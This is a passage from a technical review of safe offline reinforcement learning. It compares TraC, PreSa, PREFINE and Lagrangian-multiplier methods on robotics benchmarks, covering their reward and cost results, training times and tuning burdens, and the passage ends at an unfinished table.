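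*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better and needed fewer labels. But it also argues that the older assumption may do little harm, because an exact optimal advantage leads to the same optimal policies when it is mistakenly used as a reward. So a method that fits a reward model to preferences based on regret can still end up with a good policy.

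*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that Hejna and colleagues treat optimal advantage and regret as the same quantity. The optimal advantage of an action assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, whereas the regret of recorded behaviour should also reflect what the policy that produced it went on to do. For example, a robot's sensible turn has a high optimal advantage even if the robot then drives badly. The paper argues that ignoring this difference causes training to treat recorded segments as optimal when they are not. The objection matters for safe offline learning because DSRL mixes trajectories from many policies, some of them reckless.

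Hejna and colleagues prove that their method finds the optimal policy given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward function, though not necessarily the right one. In simulated manipulation tasks, the method matched methods based on reinforcement learning while using a quarter as many parameters, and with denser preferences it outperformed them on five of six tasks.

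They also concede that, with finite data, very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose the robot has a third action, driving on the pavement, that never appears in the data. Suppose also that the reference policy chooses all three actions equally often. One new policy drives slowly 75% of the time and fast 25% of the time. Another drives slowly 3% of the time, fast 1%, and on the pavement 96%. Both have a loss of 0.288, because slow driving is three times as likely as fast driving in each.

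In the original objective, the penalty for leaving the reference policy rules out the second policy, because that objective averages over the actions of the policy being trained. The derived loss is computed only on recorded actions, so the penalty has no effect on the second policy's use of the pavement.

### TraC: a policy that classifies trajectories

TraC doesn't use preferences. It sorts trajectories from a dataset with recorded rewards and costs into desirable and undesirable sets. The desirable set contains the top x% of safe trajectories by reward, and the undesirable set contains the bottom y% along with every trajectory over budget. For BulletSafetyGym, Gong and colleagues kept the best half of the safe trajectories as desirable and left out the rest. For MetaDrive, they kept the best quarter. For SafetyGymnasium, they used the best half as desirable and put the worst half in the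 undesirable set with the over-budget trajectories.

In the desirable set, trajectories with higher reward get more weight, from 0.7 to 1. In the undesirable set, all unsafe trajectories have a weight of 1, and safe ones get more weight the lower their reward is.

The designer could then simply raise the log-probability of desirable actions and lower that of undesirable ones. But a logarithm has no lower limit, so training could keep improving its objective by making an unlikely action even more unlikely. TraC avoids this by treating σ(S(τ)) as the probability that the trajectory is desirable. Apart from the weights, the loss is that of an ordinary binary classifier:

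> −log σ(S(τ)) if τ is desirable
>
> −log(1 − σ(S(τ))) if τ is undesirable

The classifier gives a trajectory a higher probability of being desirable if the new policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does. For example, if the robot drives slowly 75% of the time, compared with 50% under its reference policy, and α is 1, the classifier gives a slow delivery a probability of 0.6 of being desirable and a fast one a probability of 1/3. The loss is 0.51 for the slow delivery and 0.41 for the fast one. As fast driving becomes rarer, its loss approaches zero, and so does the pressure to reduce it further.

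The log ratio has a simple form in the published experiments. The network outputs one action, π(s), for each state, and Gong and colleagues use the negative squared distance between that action and the recorded one as the log-probability. The log ratio for a step is therefore

> ‖π_ref(s) − a‖² − ‖π(s) − a‖²

The log ratio measures how much closer the new policy comes to the recorded action than the reference policy does. For example, if the recorded steering angle was 0.5 and the reference policy outputs 0.3 while the new policy outputs 0.4, the log ratio is (0.5 − 0.3)² − (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. TraC moves the output towards the recorded action on desirable trajectories and away from it on undesirable ones.

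Under this formula, an undesirable example also gives the policy something to move away from but no particular direction to go. When Gong and colleagues trained policies on undesirable trajectories alone, the policies usually earned very little reward, and on a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, they were also very unsafe. Training on desirable trajectories alone gave high rewards and fairly low costs. Using both sets gave the best results, but most of the useful information seems to come from the desirable ones.

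A network with one output per state can't represent the delivery robot's mixture of fast and slow driving. Paternain and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation for policies trained with a multiplier.

Gong and colleagues tested the reference policy in two ways on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks:

| Version of TraC | Average normalised reward | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.61 | 0.52 |
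| No behaviour cloning before training | 0.12 | 2.71 |
| Reference policy replaced by a constant | 0.61 | 0.99 |

They read both results as evidence that the reference policy matters. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all the extra cost comes from the circling robot, whose cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73. On the other seven tasks, the average cost was 0.45 with either reference. Behaviour cloning may therefore help mainly by giving the new policy a good starting point, and less by supplying a reference to compare it with.

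TraC was less sensitive to its other settings. One controls the ratio of the desirable set's total weight to the undesirable set's. Raising this setting from 0.25 to 2 reduced the reward on three tasks by 0.01 to 0.08. Gong and colleagues attribute this to a higher setting putting less weight on desirable trajectories. In their formula it puts more weight on them, so either the formula or the explanation must be wrong.

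### PreSa: a constraint on classification

PreSa replaces the recorded rewards and costs that TraC needs with preferences and safety labels for 10,000 pairs of short trajectory segments.

The preferences go into the loss derived above. The safety labels go into a classifier similar to TraC's, with two changes that Gong and colleagues adapted from Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, a method for language models. That method draws on prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

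PreSa first subtracts a reference point z, the average score of the recorded segments. For a segment with safety label y (+1 or −1), the probability of the correct label is

> p = σ(y(S − z))

PreSa then uses 1 − p as the loss, where TraC uses −log p. If a safe segment scores 4 below the reference point, the gradient pushing its score up is 0.98 with −log p but only 0.018 with 1 − p. At the reference point, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.25. PreSa therefore learns mostly from borderline segments and very little from those the policy gets badly wrong. That helps if those segments are mislabelled, but not if they show a real danger that the policy hasn't learned to avoid.

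Reward and safety can pull in different directions, since an unsafe segment may earn the higher reward of a pair. PreSa balances them with a constraint:

> minimise the preference loss, subject to average p ≥ δ

δ is 0.95 for BulletSafetyGym and 0.9 for SafetyGymnasium. A Lagrange multiplier ν enforces the constraint, rising while the average is below δ and falling while it is above. Gong and colleagues, who propose a direct method, make the usual argument for multipliers, that adjusting ν avoids the overemphasis on one goal that a fixed weight can cause. They also list the constrained optimisation among PreSa's limitations because it can be complex to solve.

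The multiplier ν is easier to set correctly here than in offline Q-learning. Average p is calculated exactly on the recorded segments, so a critic's underestimate of the cost can't keep ν at zero. But δ isn't a cost budget, because average p isn't a cost.

Suppose half of the robot's recorded deliveries are slow and labelled safe, and the other half are fast and labelled unsafe. With the same 50–50 reference policy and α at 1, a policy that drives fast on a quarter of its deliveries has an average p of 0.63. To reach 0.9, it can drive fast on at most 1.2% of them. The usual value of δ would therefore rule out a policy that meets the budget exactly.

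A policy can also meet a requirement on the average while misclassifying some segments most of the time. If it classifies 90% of segments correctly with probability 0.99 and the other 10% with probability only 0.1, the average is 0.901, which satisfies a δ of 0.9. Gong and colleagues first describe a set of policies that classify every segment correctly with probability at least δ, but their algorithm enforces only the average.

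Gong and colleagues prove that the average of p over a dataset of N segments is close to its true average, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For 20,000 independent segments, the part of the bound that accounts for chance is about 0.01 at 95% confidence. Another part depends on how flexible the policy network is. The proof covers new segments drawn from the same source as the dataset, but a deployed policy chooses its own actions and reaches its own states. The proof therefore doesn't support their claim that a policy that looks safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed.

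The experiments give better evidence about what each part contributes. These are averages over the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks:

| Version of PreSa | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| δ of 0.85 instead of 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.68 |
| δ of 0.55 instead of 0.95 | 0.51 | 2.54 |
| No reference point | 0.53 | 1.93 |
| α of 0.4 instead of 0.2 in the preference loss | 0.43 | 1.26 |
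| α of 0.5 instead of 1 in the safety score | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| No pairs in which the preferred segment was unsafe | 0.05 | 1.77 |

Raising δ makes the policy safer, so a designer can use δ to control caution. But to find the value that matches a particular budget, the designer has to run the resulting policies and measure their costs.

Every other value of α that Gong and colleagues tried, in either part of PreSa's loss, put the average cost over budget, so on these averages their description of PreSa as generally robust to its settings is overstated. A designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't tune these settings by comparing average costs, and the same is true of O3SRL's list of multipliers.

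The last row of the table shows that policies became less safe and earned almost no reward after the removal of pairs that favour an unsafe segment, including those where both segments were unsafe. This is surprising, because removing those pairs should make the preferences safer. The smaller dataset can't explain the loss of reward, because PreSa still earned 0.42 when Gong and colleagues trained it on just 100 unfiltered pairs. They conclude that the policy still learns how to do the task from comparisons between unsafe segments.

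PreSa also weights safe and unsafe segments differently, because one kind often outnumbers the other. On four tasks, removing these weights raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72 and cut the reward from 0.28 to 0.02.

On the same four tasks, Gong and colleagues flipped some of the safety labels to imitate human error. With 10% of the labels wrong, every policy stayed within budget. With 20% wrong, one went over, and with 30% wrong, two did. Wrong preferences did less damage to safety, and all four policies stayed within budget with 30% of the preferences flipped, though on one task the reward fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

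### PREFINE: comparisons with the policy's own actions

TraC and PreSa learn from large labelled datasets, whereas PREFINE is for someone who has a policy that already earns high reward but is unsafe, and only a few examples of what to avoid. Verma and colleagues first train a reference policy by behaviour cloning on high-reward trajectories, whatever their cost. They then fine-tune a copy of it with 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories.

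DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. The equivalent for a robot is two actions in the same state, but two recorded trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. Verma and colleagues considered taking the second action from the nearest state in the opposite set. With only 20 unsafe trajectories, the nearest state may be quite different, and the borrowed action may make no sense. PREFINE therefore samples the missing action from the policy it is training. Each update has four steps:

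1. The algorithm draws equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories.
2. At every state of a safe trajectory, it samples an action from the current policy and treats the recorded action as the better of the two.
3. At every state of an unsafe trajectory, it also samples an action, but treats the recorded action as the worse of the two.
4. It computes Δ, the log ratio of the better action minus that of the worse one, and updates the policy to reduce the loss.

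Every pair contributes −log σ(αΔ) to the loss. Pairs from safe trajectories also contribute an imitation term, −w log π(a⁺|s), where a⁺ is the recorded action and w is the imitation weight. This term raises the absolute probability of the recorded action, not just its probability relative to an alternative. This addresses the pavement problem, because a policy that drives slowly only 3% of the time has a high imitation loss.

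Verma and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a type of generative network, for the policy. Unlike the single-output networks in TraC and PreSa, it can represent several ways of acting in the same state.

### Are the sampled actions really worse?

PREFINE assumes that an action sampled from the current policy is worse than the recorded action from a safe trajectory. This is plausible early in fine-tuning, because the policy is still unsafe. But if training works, the policy becomes about as safe as the recordings, and the algorithm still marks its actions as worse. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that individual comparisons may be wrong and require only that the sampled actions be worse on average, but this also eventually stops being true if training succeeds.

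To measure the noise in these comparisons, they counted mismatches, in which the safe-or-unsafe indicator for the recorded behaviour differs from the one for the sampled behaviour. The approximate rates at the beginning and end of the first 200,000 training steps were:

| Source of the second action | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (PREFINE) | 70% → 62% | 54% → 38% |
| Nearest recorded state, or the policy if there was none | 90% → 75% | 75% → 60% |

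Verma and colleagues treat mismatches as wrong labels and conclude that comparisons with the policy's own actions are cleaner and improve with training. But counting mismatches doesn't separate wrong labels from useful ones. A safe recorded action paired with an unsafe sampled one counts as a mismatch, yet it provides the contrast PREFINE needs.

The combined rate may not reveal much about the policy either. Suppose every recorded action matches the label of its trajectory, and the policy chooses an unsafe action with probability u in every state. The mismatch rate is then u for the safe trajectories and 1 − u for the unsafe ones. The algorithm draws equal numbers of both, so the overall rate is 50% however often the policy acts unsafely. The real rates differ from 50% because these assumptions don't hold exactly, so a drop from 54% to 38% is hard to interpret.

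PREFINE's final HalfCheetah policies were well within budget. If the mismatches were wrong labels, more than 60% of the HalfCheetah comparisons would be reversed, and the preference loss should have made the policies less safe. So either many of the mismatches were useful contrasts, or the comparisons had little influence on the result. Reporting how often the supposedly better action was actually safer, separately for safe and unsafe trajectories, would help to settle this.

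Mathematically, the sampled actions should have little influence. Suppose the policy drives fast 80% of the time. Lowering the log-probability of a sampled fast delivery makes fast driving rarer, and lowering that of a sampled slow delivery makes fast driving more common. The second effect is four times as strong but happens a quarter as often, so the two cancel on average. This holds for any policy if all the sampled actions have the same weight and the update treats them as fixed data. In PREFINE the weights are nearly equal as long as αΔ is small, and α is only 0.05 in SafetyGymnasium and 0.2 in BulletSafetyGym.

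With the sampled actions averaged out, the remaining updates make recorded safe actions more likely and recorded unsafe actions less likely. The sampled actions would then do little to help or harm the policy, even if some were mislabelled.

### What the imitation term contributes

On safe trajectories, PREFINE is mostly behaviour cloning. At the start of fine-tuning, Δ averages zero, so the preference loss raises the log-probability of a safe recorded action with a weight of about α/2, or 0.025 in SafetyGymnasium. The imitation term raises it with weight w, which is 1.6 in SafetyGymnasium, 64 times as large. In BulletSafetyGym, w is 1, which is ten times the weight from the preference loss.

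The comparisons still seem to help, because plain behaviour cloning on the preferred trajectories had a higher cost than PREFINE on nine of the 12 tasks. The difference most likely comes from the 20 unsafe trajectories, which behaviour cloning doesn't use. PREFINE can learn from them only through the preference loss.

Those examples are useful only if the policy visits similar states. Verma and colleagues report about 70% overlap between the states in the safe and unsafe sets. But many actions in an unsafe trajectory may be harmless, and PREFINE pushes the policy away from them too. The imitation term partly corrects this where a safe trajectory contains a similar action in a similar state.

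When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term, the cost fell below that of the full method, but the policy lost the ability to do its task. They write that return "collapses below 88%" within the first 10,000 steps, though they don't say what the percentage is measured against. They explain that DPO alone controls only the relative ranking of actions, so the policy can move far from expert behaviour if it finds something safer. For example, a robot with a speed limit can stay within it by standing still.

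Verma and colleagues also varied the imitation weight and α on the Walker task. A lower imitation weight made the policy safer but reduced its reward, especially with a higher α, while a higher imitation weight increased both reward and cost. The imitation weight therefore has much the same role as the fixed penalty that a Lagrange multiplier replaces. They chose its value by testing several, and used one value for all the tasks in each suite. A designer with a new task and a specific budget would also have to find a value by trial and error.

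## Is avoiding nested optimisation faster?

Avoiding nested optimisation saves a lot of time compared with an algorithm that trains a whole policy for every value of the multiplier. But most Lagrangian methods don't train a whole policy for each value, so if a direct method is faster than they are, it must be for another reason, most likely that it trains fewer networks.

Verma and colleagues cite four papers for their claim that Lagrangian methods are computationally infeasible. One introduced CPO, which solves only a small approximate problem at each update. Another introduced PID control, which adjusts the multiplier while the policy trains. A third introduced CPQ, which has no multiplier. PREFINE's own training data also count against the claim, because some of the DSRL trajectories come from agents trained with Lagrangian methods.

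### A fully nested algorithm

Some algorithms do fit the description. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, propose an offline method that repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy from scratch that is best for the current multiplier.
2. Estimate this policy's total reward and total cost from the fixed data.
3. Average the estimates and the multipliers over all rounds so far. The averaged estimates describe a mixture, which picks one of the stored policies at random before each episode.
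4. Train another policy that is best for the average multiplier, and estimate its reward and cost.
5. Stop if the mixture does almost as well as this extra policy suggests is possible. Otherwise, change the multiplier and start the next round.

The extra policy in step 4 provides a stopping rule. Its Lagrangian is the dual function at the average multiplier, which is an upper bound on the best reward within the budget. In the delivery robot's four-step cycle, the multipliers average 1.6, so the bound is 4 + 1.6 = 5.6. The mixture of the four policies earns 5.5 and exactly meets the budget, so it is within 0.1 of that best reward. PPO-Lagrangian has no such test. Offline, however, the test depends on estimated rewards and costs, so a policy that is over budget can pass if its cost is underestimated.

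Chemingui and colleagues point out that, with one constraint, each round trains two policies and runs four evaluations. Each of these six jobs is itself a loop. The training algorithm, fitted Q iteration, fits a network to a set of targets, uses the result to compute new targets, and repeats. The evaluations work the same way, but for a fixed policy.

Suppose the multiplier has to change 50 times. An online algorithm that trained each policy for a million steps would need 50 million steps. If each of the six offline jobs took a million gradient steps, 50 rounds would take 300 million. Steps 1 and 2 account for half of this work and the stopping test for the other half, so running the test only every tenth round would cut the total to 165 million.

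Fifty rounds may not be enough, either. Le and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops within

> 16 B² G² log(m + 1) / ω²

rounds, where B limits the sum of the multipliers, G is the highest possible cost, m is the number of constraints and ω is the gap at which the algorithm stops. For the delivery robot, with B = 2, G = 4 and a gap of 1, the bound is about 710 rounds. Halving the gap raises it to about 2,840. These are worst cases, and in the published test on a small grid world the gap closed quickly.

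Even this algorithm was feasible on a moderately difficult problem. Le and colleagues used it to train a simulated racing car from camera images, with about 94,000 recorded steps and separate limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The early mixtures broke the braking limit, but the final one met both limits and drove about as well as an online agent trained without those limits. For much larger problems, they suggest less exact updates that need less computation, but leave these to future work.

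### What a single loop adds

PPO-Lagrangian changes the multiplier after each short policy update. If a run lasts a million steps and the multiplier changes every 20,000, it changes 50 times during the run. Training may take longer than without a constraint, since the multiplier takes time to settle and may oscillate. But it would have to take 50 times as long to be as slow as the nested version.

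The method also has to train a cost critic and store one extra number. In the CRAX experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, the policy network is small and each critic has five layers of 256 units. For their simplest robot, which observes 62 numbers, the policy has about 5,300 weights and each critic has about 280,000, so adding a cost critic almost doubles the number of weights to train. The extra critic doesn't add to the time spent simulating the robot, so the whole run should take at most about twice as long. RCPO avoids this extra training because it has only one critic.

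A single loop can also work offline. O3SRL needs no separate cost critic, and choosing among its five multipliers takes very little computation. Chemingui and colleagues trained each policy for 100,000 iterations. Even if every iteration included the ten gradient steps that O3SRL takes between changes of the multiplier, the total would be a million steps, the same as one of the 300 jobs in the nested example. PREFINE trains for 500,000 iterations, so it and O3SRL take a broadly similar number of steps.

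PreSa is a direct method that also uses a multiplier, which is another reason to doubt that slow training is due to multipliers. Direct methods save computation mainly by not using critics.

The objection to nesting is strongest for robots that learn in the real world. At 20 actions per second, a million steps take about 14 hours, and 50 million take 29 days of continuous operation. The objection also applies to the exact dual method that Paternain and colleagues analyse.

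### PREFINE's timings

Verma and colleagues measured training times on one task, in which a simulated two-legged robot walks under a speed limit. PREFINE took about 1.5 hours, while CPQ and SafeDICE each took more than 10. SafeDICE is an offline imitation method that avoids the behaviour of unsafe demonstrators by matching the new policy's behaviour to a reweighted version of the data. Verma and colleagues describe the difference as a tenfold speedup, but 10 hours is only 6.7 times as long as 1.5, and a tenfold speedup would require the other methods to take 15 hours.

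The PREFINE paper attributes the difference to PREFINE's single backward pass per batch, compared with the nested optimisation or distribution matching in CPQ and SafeDICE. But neither of those is a standard Lagrangian baseline, and CPQ trains its critics alongside the policy rather than training a new policy for each of a series of multipliers. The experiment therefore can't show how much time PREFINE saves by avoiding a multiplier. A comparison with BCQ-Lagrangian, BEAR-Lagrangian or O3SRL would have been a better test.

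All the methods used the same batch size and number of training iterations. At 500,000 iterations, PREFINE took about 11 milliseconds per iteration, and the others took at least 72. So PREFINE was faster because each iteration took less time, not because it needed fewer. Verma and colleagues say that it converges faster, but we can't tell this from total training times when the number of iterations is fixed. CPQ, for example, might have reached its final performance after two hours and not improved in the other eight.

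Training more networks could explain much of the gap. CPQ updates at least a reward critic and a cost critic as well as the policy, and computing the critics' targets takes extra passes through the networks. Differences in code may also explain some of it, since Verma and colleagues used the original authors' code where they could and rewrote other baselines themselves. They argue that their controls rule out differences in implementation, but matching the size of the networks doesn't make two programs equally efficient.

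The paper is also inconsistent about the hardware. The description of the experiments lists an NVIDIA A100 for all of them, but the timing section and the appendix list a V100, which is older and slower. The comparison between methods is still valid if they all ran on the same machine, as Verma and colleagues say. But the 1.5 hours is hard to compare with timings from other papers, because it's unclear which GPU it refers to.

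The 1.5 hours also seems to leave out the time to train the reference policy, which PREFINE needs before fine-tuning can start. The appendix lists the figure as the duration of fine-tuning, although the conclusion describes it as "end-to-end training". Leaving out this time is reasonable if the designer already has a reference policy, which is the situation PREFINE is meant for. If the designer has only a dataset, the comparison should include it, because CPQ trains from scratch. Training the reference policy by behaviour cloning should add no more than 1.5 hours for the same number of iterations, because each update is simpler than PREFINE's. PREFINE would then take up to three hours and still be more than three times as fast as the other two methods.

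So PREFINE is probably quicker to train than methods with several critics, at least on this task. That is useful, but it's a much narrower claim than saying Lagrangian methods are infeasible.

### Faster simulation

An online Lagrangian method spends much of its time collecting experience, so a faster simulator can save more time than a change of algorithm. CRAX runs both the physics and the training on a GPU. Tomilin and colleagues compared its simulation speed with that of Safety-Gymnasium, which simulates its robots on a CPU, on three tasks and identical hardware:

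| | Peak steps per second |
|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 3,000 to 20,000 |
| CRAX, humanoid with a speed limit | about 340,000 |
| CRAX, the other two tasks | about 1 million |

CRAX's peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, though the paper's abstract puts the gain in training speed at up to 200 times. CRAX gets this speed by simulating thousands of robots at once. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few robots, but it ran out of memory on the test machine with more than 256. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one H100 GPU, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. This gain of about 26 times is near the bottom of the measured range.

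These speeds change which algorithms are practical. An ordinary PPO run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. If the cost critic doubled that time, PPO-Lagrangian would take 26 minutes. A nested method that trained 50 ordinary PPO policies, one for each multiplier, would take about 11 hours, so it could run overnight. At Safety-Gymnasium's peak speeds, simulating the steps for one policy would take 7 to 46 hours, and simulating them for 50 policies would take two weeks to three months.

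Many tasks need far fewer steps than this. To check that CRAX behaves like the older Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in both on a four-legged robot with a speed limit. The reward levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the cost oscillated around the budget in both. Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 tasks, including a version of this one. So a standard Lagrangian method can learn at least one of PREFINE's test tasks within two million steps if a simulator is available.

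In that test, one version needed almost twice as many steps as the other, although the algorithm and the task were nominally the same. Tomilin and colleagues point to differences in how the simulators handle contact and in the details of the two PPO programs. A twofold difference between two methods could therefore come from their code alone.

The 13 minutes and the 1.5 hours don't show that online training is faster than PREFINE, because the tasks and GPUs were different and the online agent had a simulator that supplied the true cost at every step. Faster simulation of robots doesn't help a hospital that has only records of past treatment. PREFINE's speed matters most in cases like this, where the alternatives are other offline methods.

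### Tuning and repeated runs

A designer needs more computing time than one run takes, because finding good settings takes many runs. This is the main computational argument for a multiplier over a fixed penalty. Trying ten values for each penalty takes 100 runs with two constraints and 1,000 with three. In the racing task, Le and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed penalties for the two constraints. With fitted Q iteration, only about 10% of the policies met both limits, and with another standard algorithm none did.

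A multiplier still has settings to tune, but they may matter less. Tomilin and colleagues raised the learning rate of PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier from 3 to 30 on three tasks with a budget of 25. On two of them, the cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2. On the third, it was 24.0 at the lowest rate and 28.3 at the highest, so the learning rate sometimes still needs checking.

PREFINE replaces the multiplier with two settings, the imitation weight and α. Verma and colleagues considered four values of each, or 16 combinations. Running each combination once on a single task would take 24 hours at 1.5 hours per run, though one search can serve a suite of similar tasks.

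Random variation also makes repeated runs necessary. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods with 20 random seeds and calculated how precise the average score would be with fewer. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score. This fell to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, then narrowed slowly as more were added. Small samples could also look more reliable than they were. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

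Repeated runs make a short training time more valuable. Verma and colleagues tested three cost thresholds with five seeds each, so each task needed at least 15 runs. Fifteen runs take 22.5 hours with PREFINE and more than 150 hours with CPQ. A designer who changes the budget also has to sort the trajectories again and repeat the fine-tuning, but can keep the same reference policy. Repetition adds the most training time for a nested algorithm, since ten seeds with 50 multipliers each would mean training 500 policies.

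### A fairer comparison

A fair test would run PREFINE, TraC, O3SRL and BCQ-Lagrangian on the same GPU and datasets, with code in the same framework. It should also include plain behaviour cloning and an offline algorithm without a cost constraint, to show how much time each method adds to its baseline. The total time should include training any reference policy and the runs used for tuning.

The test should also measure how long each method takes to reach a chosen reward while staying within budget, instead of how long it takes to finish a fixed number of iterations. Otherwise a method could look fast because its iterations are quick, even if it never learned the task. A simulator could check the policies at regular intervals, as long as the results didn't influence training and the time spent checking didn't count. Each method would need at least five seeds, preferably ten.

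O3SRL could be used for a simple test of how much time nesting adds. It has a setting for the number of gradient steps between changes of the multiplier, normally 10. Raising this to 1,000 and then to 100,000 would make the program close to a nested algorithm while leaving the networks, data and hardware unchanged, so any increase in the time needed to reach the target would come from nesting. If PREFINE were still faster than O3SRL at the usual setting of 10, something other than nesting would have to explain the difference, such as the critics that O3SRL trains and PREFINE doesn't.

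## Which methods stay within budget, and how much reward they give up

In published results, the direct methods stay within budget far more often than the older offline methods that use a Lagrange multiplier. But cloning the safe trajectories is much simpler and nearly as safe, and on some tasks it earns as much reward.

Comparing methods by reward alone makes no sense, because a policy can often get more reward by exceeding its cost budget. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, for example, BCQ-Lagrangian had the highest average reward of any method in TraC's comparison, 0.74, but its average cost was more than three times the budget. A designer couldn't use most of the policies that produced that score.

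### TraC on all 38 tasks

In the TraC paper, Gong and colleagues compare their method with seven others on every DSRL task. In the table below, "0.61 at 0.52" means an average normalised reward of 0.61 and an average normalised cost of 0.52, where a cost of 1 or less is safe. The last two columns come from adding up the paper's results for individual tasks. The final column counts a task's reward only if its average cost was within budget, and counts zero otherwise.

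| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Safe tasks, out of 38 | Reward from safe tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraC | 0.40 at 0.92 | 0.61 at 0.52 | 0.53 at 0.55 | 34 | 0.40 |
| Cloning of safe trajectories (BC-Safe) | 0.34 at 0.75 | 0.52 at 0.82 | 0.18 at 0.58 | 31 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) | 0.54 at 1.06 | 0.68 at 1.04 | 0.42 at 0.80 | 21 | 0.29 |
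| CPQ | 0.27 at 2.79 | 0.33 at 1.12 | −0.06 at 0.06 | 20 | 0.03 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.39 at 2.70 | 0.48 at 3.80 | 0.02 at 0.39 | 14 | 0.00 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 at 3.29 | 0.74 at 3.11 | 0.54 at 2.05 | 8 | 0.10 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 at 2.65 | 0.55 at 2.55 | 0.58 at 2.77 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Cloning of all trajectories (BC-All) | 0.46 at 3.03 | 0.64 at 3.36 | 0.42 at 2.06 | 7 | 0.07 |

TraC has the best record on both measures. It stayed within budget on every BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive task and exceeded it on four tasks, all in SafetyGymnasium.

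BCQ-Lagrangian performed poorly. It was safe on eight tasks, only one more than BC-All, which copies the whole dataset and ignores cost, and the two methods had similar average costs in all three suites. The multiplier seems to have had almost no effect, as we would expect if the cost critic underestimated the cost and kept the multiplier too low. We can't confirm this explanation from these scores, because they don't include the multiplier or the critic's predictions.

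Oscillation is a less likely cause. Both Lagrangian baselines in the code that Liu and colleagues released with the benchmark use a PID multiplier, which is designed to damp oscillations. If TraC's comparison used that code, the damping didn't help.

BEAR-Lagrangian and CPQ were safe on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but their average rewards were 0.02 and −0.06. They kept to the budget without doing the tasks, so a count of safe tasks can be as misleading as an average reward.

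CDT is a closer competitor to TraC than its count of 21 safe tasks suggests. In two suites, its average cost was only 4% to 6% over budget, and it earned more reward than TraC. If the designer could tolerate costs 10% over budget, CDT would count as safe on 24 tasks and BC-Safe on 34. TraC's count would stay at 34, because its four failures had costs of 1.85 to 3.21.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because each result comes from three random seeds per budget and the paper's two tables disagree slightly. One gives TraC an average cost of 0.52 on BulletSafetyGym, while the one with results for individual tasks gives 0.55.

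### What cloning safe trajectories already achieves

BC-Safe is the right baseline for a direct method like TraC, because it also uses no critics or cost models. Any benefit from what TraC adds should therefore appear as an improvement over BC-Safe.

The improvement is mostly in reward. Both methods were safe on 30 tasks, and TraC earned more on 26 of those, with an average of 0.45 against 0.31. Most of the gain comes from MetaDrive:

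| Tasks on which both methods were safe | BC-Safe reward | TraC reward |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (16) | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| BulletSafetyGym (6) | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| MetaDrive (8) | 0.18 | 0.54 |

TraC's advantage is less consistent on safety. BC-Safe had a lower average cost in SafetyGymnasium. When a simulated cheetah had to run under a speed limit, BC-Safe earned a reward of 0.88 at a cost of 0.54, while TraC earned 0.96 at a cost of 2.5. TraC also had a higher cost than BC-Safe on a similar swimming task, 3.21 against 1.07.

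Some of TraC's extra reward may come from its choice of data rather than its classifier. BC-Safe imitates every safe trajectory, including those with very low rewards, while TraC imitates only the better ones. TraC is most selective in MetaDrive, where its advantage is largest. When Gong and colleagues included more of the safe trajectories on one MetaDrive task, TraC's reward fell. The same change hardly affected its reward on a BulletSafetyGym task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle.

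The obvious test is to clone the same high-reward safe trajectories that TraC uses. The TraC comparison doesn't include this test, but the PREFINE comparison has a similar baseline, for which Verma and colleagues cloned 100 safe, high-reward trajectories per task. These policies had an average reward of 0.64 on five BulletSafetyGym tasks. In TraC's results for the same tasks, BC-Safe averaged 0.50 and TraC averaged 0.62.

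So selecting better trajectories could account for most of TraC's advantage in this suite. The evidence is only suggestive, because PREFINE's tests used looser budgets, which allow more reward. Still, for a designer with recorded rewards and costs, cloning the best safe trajectories is a sensible first step before trying more complex methods.

### PreSa against baselines with true costs

PreSa's task is harder than TraC's because PreSa learns without recorded rewards or costs. In the PreSa paper, Gong and colleagues nevertheless claim that the method "matches or surpasses" offline methods that are given the true rewards and costs.

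The paper's main results cover 17 of the 38 tasks. On the ten from SafetyGymnasium, PreSa had an average reward of 0.22 and an average cost of 0.78. BC-Safe had a higher reward, 0.27, and a lower cost, 0.63. The claim is therefore wrong for SafetyGymnasium, even on the tasks the paper presents as representative.

In the full results, in the paper's appendix, PreSa's average cost over all 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks rises from 0.78 to 1.23, which is over budget. The main table omits PreSa's three worst violations in that suite, with costs of 5.89, 4.11 and 2.86. It also omits the BulletSafetyGym task with a circling four-legged robot, where PreSa's cost was 3.78.

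The next table covers all 38 tasks. The counts again come from the individual results.

| Method | Learns from | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
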